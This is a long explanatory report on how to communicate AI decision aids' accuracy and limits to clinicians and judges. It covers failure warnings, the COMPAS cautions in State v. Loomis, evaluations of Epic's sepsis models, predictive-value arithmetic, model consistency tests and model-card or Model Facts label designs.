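Cabrera and colleagues used warnings instead of lessons. Their software displayed each warning next to the cases it applied to. One warning, for example, was that the AI was only 20% accurate for that type of case. The 225 participants were divided among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw those answers with warnings.

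The researchers simulated the AI, which let them decide where it would fail. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, 40% of the five from one problem group and 20% of the five from another. For the reviews, the problem groups were very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

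On the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. On the satellite images, the warnings made no significant difference, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with the AI's answers alone, so the study is weaker evidence for warnings than its headline result suggests.

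The warning helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own but did worse when the AI gave them wrong answers without a warning, and adding the warning restored their accuracy. With the reviews, it made no significant difference on the problem groups. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it. Yet a review could only be genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answers in groups where it was 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. An error rate may be harder to act on than it looks unless the warning also includes instructions.

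### Tests with radiologists and radiographers

The participants in these experiments were not professionals making decisions in their own field. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) came closer to medical practice in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*. They taught 20 radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres about software that detects lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The tutorial used three scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the software had missed. Half the radiologists also answered questions about the software's abilities and received feedback.

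Both versions of the tutorial significantly improved the radiologists' understanding of the software. Each radiologist then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the software's advice. They changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments and their estimate of cancer risk in 32, with no significant difference between the two versions. Everyone received some tutorial, so the study can't show whether learning about the software's pitfalls changed how the radiologists used it.

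Two papers recommend teaching users about an AI system's weaknesses, but neither tests such teaching. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiographers and students, found that even a poor AI system could improve their accuracy, but that they tended to follow its diagnosis and sometimes did worse as a result. It recommends more education, including on a system's strengths and weaknesses. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review, proposes simulations in which clinicians work through past failures, such as periods when a smaller share of a sepsis model's alerts were correct.

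### Why a good warning can still go wrong

Users have to recognise when a warning applies to the case in front of them. In Stringham's study, people became much worse at predicting the AI's failures on some subjects after the teaching, falling from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that did not fit. Software can do the matching instead, as in Cabrera and colleagues' study. This would work for the X-ray example if the image file records the patient's position, but not for a warning about "patients who seem confused". The evidence is also mixed, since Mozannar's on-screen rules produced no significant gain on either task and added about six seconds per exam question.

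People also stop paying attention to long lists. Cabrera and colleagues point to research on alert fatigue, in which people who see too many messages begin to ignore them all. They suggest including only the most common or most dangerous failures. A shorter list is easier to remember but omits more errors, and the developer has to decide how to weigh a frequent nuisance against a rare failure that could kill someone.

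A warning can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. The difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o shows how much a list of warnings might have to change. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis and issuing new descriptions with each update. In the review and bird tasks, people with warnings improved as they worked through the 30 cases, which gives the researchers hope that users could adjust quickly. But they didn't test an update, and unlearning an old warning may be harder than learning a first one.

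The biggest worry is that people will read a list of known failures as a promise that everything else is safe. Cabrera and colleagues report that people with warnings relied more on the AI for cases that carried no warning, although the resulting difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. This did no harm in their experiment because the AI was right on 95% of those cases. In a hospital, some of the cases without a warning will belong to groups on which nobody has tested the AI. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping a general warning alongside the specific ones and listing the kinds of patient for whom it has no results, so that doctors don't mistake missing evidence for good performance.

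### The cautions in State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Loomis scored high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

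Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores. But they barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether he can safely live in the community under supervision. They also required every report containing the scores to carry written cautions to the judge:

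- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
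- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, and called for regular updates as new evidence appeared. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the cautions would probably not work. Judges would learn that studies had "raised questions" but not how serious the questions were, so they would not know how far to discount a score. They also could not examine the formula, which was secret, and might not understand it if they could. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

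The comment also argued that judges are under pressure to rely on risk scores. Many states and legal bodies encourage judges to use them, and people tend to give numbers from an apparent expert more weight than other evidence. People also tend to anchor on a figure they have already seen, even a poor one. A judge could read all the cautions, believe them, and still pass a longer sentence without noticing the score's influence. The comment recommended stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods.

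The case offers some evidence on how judges treat written limits. The background report already included an instruction that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. Even so, the prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. He later explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, although he had not seen the five cautions at sentencing. He may well have been right, but people are bad at judging how much anchoring has affected them.

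In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan examined sentencing data from Virginia, a state often held up as a model for using risk assessment, and surveyed its judges. They found that use of the assessments varied greatly and that the judges were divided about them. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, reports a randomised experiment with fictional cases, which suggests that risk scores lead people to give more weight to the danger of reoffending relative to the other aims of a sentence. Neither study compares judges who received written cautions with judges who did not, so the court's hopes and the critics' doubts remain untested.

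The five cautions are mostly general. They give a judge reasons to doubt COMPAS but no way to tell which scores deserve more doubt. Elsewhere in its opinion, the court quoted the corrections department's explanation that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. It also cited a California study in which the scale for general reoffending met the usual standard of accuracy but the scale for violence did not. A judge could have learned from this evidence to be especially wary of a high violence score for a young man with no history of violence.

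Race would be harder to handle this way. The court cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of about 10,000 defendants in Florida, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputes this finding. A caution could include the error rates, but defendants also have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race, so a judge could not discount only Black defendants' scores.

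## Evaluation: reporting how well a system works

One of the cautions in the Loomis case told judges that nobody had yet completed a validation study of COMPAS for Wisconsin. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert has a similar problem, since the developer's figures probably come from other hospitals. She also has to work out which figure answers her question. Evaluations of medical software usually report several, and three matter most to her:

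- Sensitivity: the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags.
- Specificity: the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value: the share of the system's alerts that are correct.

To calculate sensitivity or specificity, an evaluator takes patients whose diagnoses are known and checks whether the system flagged them. A doctor whose patient has been flagged needs the positive predictive value instead, because she knows the system's output and wants to know the diagnosis.

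### One system on two wards

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A hospital runs it on 1,000 patients on its general wards, where 5% have sepsis, and on 1,000 patients in a high-risk unit, where 30% do.

| | General wards | High-risk unit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 240 |
| False alerts | 95 | 70 |
| All alerts | 135 | 310 |
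| Positive predictive value | 30% | 77% |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert | 10 | 60 |

On the general wards, the system flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis. It also flags 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis, which adds 95 false alerts, so most of its alerts are wrong. The high-risk unit has more sick patients to find and fewer others to set off false alerts. The software is identical in both places, and only the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, is different. The general formula is:

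positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. The system classifies 89.5% of patients correctly on the general wards and 87% in the high-risk unit, so it looks slightly better in the place where users should trust its alerts much less. A program that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate on the general wards.

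Sepsis is also more common among unflagged patients in the high-risk unit (60 of 690, or 9%) than among those on the general wards (10 of 865, or about 1%). A doctor in the high-risk unit should therefore take an alert more seriously, and be less reassured when there isn't one.

Doctors can apply the same arithmetic to one patient by using the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8. If a doctor puts her patient's chance of sepsis at 5% before the alert, the alert raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, which is a 30% chance. If she puts it at 30% before the alert, it rises to 77%. This is valid only if the alert adds something she had not already considered. If her estimate and the alert are both based on the same fast pulse, multiplying by 8 counts the pulse twice.

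The example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards. Real systems often do better on some kinds of patient than on others, so a doctor can't reliably work out the figure for her ward from a test done elsewhere.

### Four kinds of evidence

A figure means little unless the reader knows what sort of test produced it. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

1. Development data. The developer trains the model on some records and tests it on others from the same collection. This can catch a model that has merely memorised its training cases. It can't show what happens in a hospital with different patients, equipment or record-keeping.
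2. External validation. Someone tests the model on data from other places or times, usually old records. The result is more convincing if the testers don't work for the developer.
3. Prospective use. The model scores new patients as they arrive, using whatever information is available at that moment. Evaluators may hide the scores from clinicians, as the Duke team did, or study the system after it has gone live.
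4. Randomised trial. Researchers decide by chance which patients or wards get the system, then compare what happens to the patients.

The first three mostly measure whether predictions come true. Only the randomised trial gives direct evidence that using the system helps anyone, because doctors might ignore a correct alert or already know the information in it. A sepsis trial could compare deaths or how soon patients get antibiotics.

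The ranking has limits. A trial in one city may be a worse guide to how many alerts will be false on a particular ward than a modest check of that ward's own records. Evidence about an old version of a model may not apply to a new one, even if it came from a good trial. Many hospitals also have no local evidence. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally.

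### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

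Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the tool on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospitals and found an AUC of only 0.63 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

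Out of every 1,000 hospital stays in the Michigan study, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 181 stays, but only 22 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 44 sepsis cases. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. The flagged patients whom doctors had not treated promptly made up just 7% of all sepsis cases.

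Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the discrepancy to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team chose a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

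The timing matters because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The patient's score jumps at 12:15, and he meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 4:00. An evaluator who compares the alert with the 4:00 diagnosis will credit the software with almost four hours' warning, although the doctor had started treatment before the alert appeared.

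Later work at Michigan suggested that this was a serious problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests. A model can therefore have a respectable AUC and still be useless as an early warning if most of its success comes from patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

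*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The highest matches Epic's best figure, and the lowest is worse than guessing. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Higher prevalence makes alerts more trustworthy if everything else stays the same, as with the two wards, but the hospitals with the most sepsis may also have the patients who are hardest for the model to assess.

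### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022, replacing the original regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new model also predicts a different outcome: Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection plus signs of organ dysfunction. By August 2025, Epic said, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. A doctor who reads that "the Epic model" has improved needs to find out which version her hospital uses.

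Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using the scores it produced after going live. Each site had tuned the model beforehand. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of the cases they counted as sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
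| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

This time the independent results mostly matched or exceeded the developer's claims. Epic had told the researchers that the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at its three test sites. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

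Even so, at least 74% of the alerts at each site were false, and the AUC was a poor guide to which site's alerts were most often correct. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUC and the highest specificity, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, mainly because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

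The raw scores don't transfer between hospitals either. At the thresholds in the table, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who changes hospitals could be badly wrong about what counts as a high score.

The positive predictive value also depends on what the evaluator counts. The figures in the table count each encounter once, starting from the first score above the threshold, and treat the alert as correct if sepsis follows at any later point in the stay. Wong and colleagues also judged every 15-minute score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours. By that standard, the positive predictive value was between 2% and 4%, and staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one true case. In Oregon, the same software scored 26% by the first method and 2% by the second. Both figures are accurate,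 but the first is more useful to a team that keeps a daily watchlist, and the second to a doctor deciding whether to go to a bedside immediately.

Specificity was 96% at both Michigan and MetroHealth when each score was judged separately over four hours. When each encounter was judged as a whole, specificity stayed at 96% at MetroHealth but fell to 83% at Michigan. Repeated scoring probably explains the drop. A typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient's score had many more chances to cross the threshold by accident.

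### Patients missing from the figures

Readers also need to know who an evaluation left out. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed, because the model had no reliable score for them in time, lowers the share of cases it caught there from 60% to about 42%.

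The definition of sepsis also excludes some patients, because a case required a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and at least two doses of antibiotics. Someone with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated would not be counted as a missed case, even though an early warning system should find exactly such patients.

The same definition could also make alerts look better than they are. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help the patient meet the definition, so the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the effect was probably small, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Running both models without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts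 for patient care.

A short statement for doctors at Michigan, based on this evaluation, might read:

> About one in eight patients here who reached a score of 14 developed sepsis later in their stay. That threshold caught six in ten sepsis cases in the evaluation. The evaluation left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and it did not test whether alerts save lives.

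The last sentence matters because readers could mistake live data from four health systems for proof of benefit. Wong and colleagues designed their study to measure predictions, and they call for research on whether the model affects deaths. They also cite a randomised trial that examined whether a warning system for emergency doctors and pharmacists could get antibiotics to patients sooner. Faster treatment is closer to what patients care about than a high AUC, but it does not establish that more patients survive.

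### When a high score hides inconsistent answers

General-purpose language models pose a further difficulty because the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Developers usually test these models on large sets of questions and report the share answered correctly on a single try. Because that share is an average over questions, users can learn little from it about how reliably the model will answer any particular one.

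Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers then tested 18 models from leading companies.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

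Small error rates add up quickly. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. So a doctor who tries out an assistant with one question and gets a good answer has learned less than she may think.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. It therefore concentrates on weak spots, and these numbers don't measure how often an assistant will be wrong about medicine. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. When disclosing results, developers should report repeated trials and say whether a model still answers correctly after a small change in the question.

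A test of the model alone also leaves out the person who uses it. In Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment, for example, giving people the AI's answers did not by itself make them more accurate. When a system advises someone, the more relevant score is how well they perform together.

### Telling people a system's accuracy

When a developer publishes an accuracy figure, people seem to pay attention to it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments in which people recruited online predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each participant read about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer.

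In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 40 dates each. Some received no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. These claims were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 test cases. They then chose 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so participants received identical advice and only the stated accuracy differed.

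People followed the model more often when they were told it was 90% or 95% accurate. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Halfway through, everyone saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated figure still had a statistically significant effect after that, but it explained only about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6% before the feedback. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

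The next two experiments gave different results on whether seeing a model perform poorly cancels the effect of a high stated accuracy. In the second, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The claim no longer had a significant effect once participants learned that the model had been right on only 55% of the first 20 dates, though it still did when the model had been right on all 20. In the third, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% or 90%, the claim still had an effect after participants had seen 55% accuracy. Yin and colleagues think the wider gap between the two claims made the effect easier to detect. A misleading figure may therefore keep influencing people after they have seen evidence against it, though probably less than before.

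They also did an exploratory analysis of how individual participants changed their minds, which is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. After the feedback, people generally trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. Exaggerating a system's performance may therefore reduce the trust that users would otherwise have placed in it.

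A later study of trust, Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), similarly found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than the confidence attached to its individual predictions did.

It is less clear whether the information improves decisions. Two other online speed-dating experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, compared explanations of how a model works with feedback on whether its predictions had been right. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* reports that feedback raised trust more, but that both had only modest effects on how well people performed. These findings don't contradict Yin and colleagues, who measured how often people followed the model, because following it more often helps only when the model is more likely than the person to be right.

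Combat identification shows why a higher rate of agreement is the wrong goal. Some armies have tested aids in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose one transponder in five fails. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, the device will get no reply from 60 people, of whom 50 (83%) are enemies. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, it will get no reply from 28 people, of whom only 10 (36%) are enemies. A soldier who knows only that transponders work 80% of the time might treat the lack of a reply the same way in both situations and kill a friend.

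Researchers who study these aids measure response bias, which is how readily someone chooses one answer, such as "enemy", when the evidence is ambiguous. They can compare a soldier's bias with the one that would produce the fewest errors, given the aid's reliability and the mix of friends and enemies. Relying heavily on the aid may be appropriate if it performs better than the soldier would alone. Researchers could judge doctors' responses to sepsis alerts in a similar way, counting a missed case as worse than an unnecessary test.

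Applying the speed-dating results to doctors takes some care. Participants had no expertise to fall back on and little to lose, and Yin and colleagues warn that stakes might matter more to doctors making life-or-death decisions. Nobody told participants which predictions were right, but the researchers showed them the model's real accuracy on a screen, an advantage few doctors have. A doctor on a busy ward may never find out how most of her alerts turned out, so her hospital would have to collect the outcomes and calculate the model's accuracy for her.

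## Labels and onboarding: how the information reaches clinicians

A hospital that has worked out how often its sepsis alerts are correct still has to tell the doctors who receive them, and explain the system's purpose and known weaknesses. Developers and hospitals usually do this through a short standard document, training before first use, or both. Several research teams have asked clinicians what they would want from such documents and training.

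### What clinicians ask for

*Hello AI* (2019), by Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter and colleagues at Google, reports the interviews with 21 pathologists mentioned earlier, which took place before, during and after the pathologists saw an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations, its designers' aims and the medical standards it reflected. They compared using the system to asking a colleague for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades cancers severely can allow for it, and would need similar knowledge about the software.

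A follow-up by Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, lists more concrete questions: whether the assistant has access to the patient's history, which doctors supplied the grades it was trained on, and whether it tends to grade too high or too low. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, showed 12 health professionals and 4 students a tutorial about software for assessing stroke patients' movements. The participants wanted a benchmark for the software's performance, an account of its practical benefits, and a chance to try it.

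*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians from Dutch academic or specialised hospitals and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Participants first described the information they would like to receive or provide, then commented on three descriptions of the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label and a form based on TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers.

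Most of the clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model built on patients with limited spread of cancer to the lymph nodes (stage N1) would suit a patient at stage N2. They also wanted to know whom the developers had left out, because a busy doctor might otherwise use a model for a pregnant woman without realising that the data included none.

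The clinicians also asked for the number of patients, which they took as a sign of reliability. Size is a weak sign, since Epic's first sepsis model did poorly in Michigan despite its very large data set. The clinicians found the AUC hard to use, and one pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance between sensitivity and specificity for a particular question. Several participants preferred counts of false positives and false negatives, and clinicians wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on.

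Mingels and colleagues describe what can happen without such information. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Others used it to choose initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

All this evidence concerns what people say they want. In the Dutch study, 18 of the 26 clinicians invited did not take part, and those who did may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Preferences among the three documents are also hard to interpret, because everyone saw them in the same order and may have been reacting partly to the layout. One document used bullet points, another a table and the third continuous prose.

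### From model cards to Model Facts

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models. A template in mlr3fairness, a software package for checking whether models treat groups fairly, follows their headings. It begins with basic details of the model, its intended uses and users, and its out-of-scope uses. Other sections cover factors that could affect performance, such as demographic groups or environmental conditions, and metrics suited to the type of model. Model cards are mainly a way for developers to inform other developers, and participants in the Dutch interviews liked the model card least.

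Developers at Duke found that clinicians needed more basic information, such as what data a model uses. *AI Transparency*, an article by the Duke team for the American College of Radiology, describes a user who believed that the hospital's sepsis model read all the clinical notes for signs of sepsis, but it used only structured data, such as vital signs and medications. Once clinicians were used to a tool, they also began to consider using it for other purposes.

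In the summer of 2019 the team began designing a one-page label modeled on the "Drug Facts" boxes that explain medicines to patients. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) published the first Model Facts label, for the model behind Sepsis Watch, in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. The fact sheet warning against using Duke's mortality scores to allocate beds belongs to the same series.

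The table below applies the label's sections to the sepsis model, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) calls Deep Sepsis. The number of inputs comes from Sendak, Yashar and colleagues.

| Section | What it covers | Duke's sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is, where it runs and when it last changed | Deep Sepsis, in Duke's emergency departments |
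| Summary | A short description in plain language | A model that detects sepsis so that treatment can start early |
| Mechanism | What the model predicts, for whom, when and from what data | 86 items from the health record, including vital signs and laboratory results, but not clinical notes |
| Validation and performance | Test results from this hospital and elsewhere | Performance among Duke's own patients, with links to publications |
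| Uses and directions | Who should use the output, for which patients and decisions | Clinicians, as an aid to diagnosing sepsis |
| Warnings | Where and how not to use the model | Not outside the settings where Duke evaluated it, not after a first episode of sepsis, not in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to assign treatment automatically |
| Other information | Definitions, and studies to read next | Links to further details |

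The warnings are specific enough to act on. A doctor whose patient has recovered from one episode of sepsis knows not to use the model to look for another. The instruction about intensive care also specifies that it can be lifted after further evaluation.

The performance section of the current template, DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), is a grid. It has separate rows for the training data, tests on the hospital's old records, tests on a later period, live use, other hospitals and the target population. The columns include prevalence, the AUC, the positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity, and the sensitivity at a positive predictive value of 20%.

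Fixing one measure makes the other easier to compare between hospitals. Wong and colleagues' results for Epic's second sepsis model would fit in the row for live use, because they include the positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity for each site. But if a hospital chooses a threshold that catches 80% of cases, neither column gives the figure its doctors need, so the hospital should add the positive predictive value at that threshold.

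The template also has space to state when clinicians should stop using the model and whether it informs, augments or replaces their judgment. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* expands the label to cover the 31 source attributes that US certification rules require. The label now has about 50 fields besides the grid, including ones for funding, fairness reviews and criteria for updating the model. A hospital's AI committee might need all of them, but a doctor probably wouldn't read that far. In the Dutch interviews, people liked the first page of the Model Facts label more than any other part of any document.

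### Labels for buyers, databases and patients

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and software companies, released a draft of its own card in late 2024. It made the card freely available on GitHub the following January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024) shares the headings "Uses and Directions" and "Warnings" with Duke's label and adds fields for clinical risk level, security accreditation and any foundation model (a large general-purpose model) in the product.

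These additions suit a hospital that is choosing between products. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 36 health systems and AI companies were moving ahead with the cards as a first step towards simpler procurement. CHAI also has a public registry, where the company Aidoc has posted a completed card for software that prioritises scans showing bleeding in the brain. A purchaser can look through the registry before signing a contract, but it is less useful to a doctor who has never heard of it.

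*SMART* (Lohachab, Jung and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on information that a computer can check. It adapts the model card into seven sections and illustrates them with an invented model that predicts flare-ups of the lung disease COPD over the next 12 months. An ordinary model card might describe its patients as "adults with COPD". The SMART card defines them as people aged 40 or older with at least 12 months of records and a diagnosis under code 255573 in OMOP, a shared standard for organising health records.

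A hospital that uses OMOP can run this definition on its own records, find the patients who fit it, and compare them with the training group. This partly answers the Dutch clinicians' main question, though a match between the two groups doesn't guarantee that the model suits any individual patient. SMART also has separate fields for the clinical function, the patient group, the setting, the uses to avoid and the warnings. Without these fields, developers might combine this information in one paragraph or leave some of it out.

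SMART lists the performance a developer claims separately from the performance someone has validated. Lohachab and colleagues cite the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures for the first sepsis model as a reason to do so. Their example card lists a claimed AUC of 0.78 and has placeholders marked as pending for the validated figures, so a hospital can see that the 0.78 is only the developer's claim. But SMART doesn't yet require an independent party to vouch for a "validated" figure, so a developer could fill in that field as well. The evaluation used example cards to test the software, but it didn't test whether clinicians understood the cards.

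Moon, Tamura and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (2026). They argue that typical clinicians and patients find the metrics and jargon in the Duke and CHAI labels difficult. Their label has eight sections, and the developer should write the main text at the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old. Clinicians can open a more technical layer with details including the model's design, the methods of any clinical studies and the handling of health records.

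The label also covers dangers that a sepsis label doesn't need to cover. Developers have to state whether the product is suitable during a crisis, whether its answers could put someone in danger, and where to turn if it can't help. The filled-in example is for a hypothetical chatbot that supports people with schizophrenia. Members of an American Psychiatric Association committee developed the label and revised it after presentations and a small survey, but they have not yet formally tested it with its intended users.

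### What to put in a label, in training and on the screen

Participants in the study by Mingels and colleagues wanted the essentials visible at once and the details available on request. They wanted this information in the software as well as in workshops or online courses. A hospital can divide the material by when a doctor needs it. The times below are rough estimates.

| | Most useful content | Time for the doctor |
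|---|---|---|
| Label, read once and kept for reference | Purpose, exclusions, training population, local performance, version | A few minutes |
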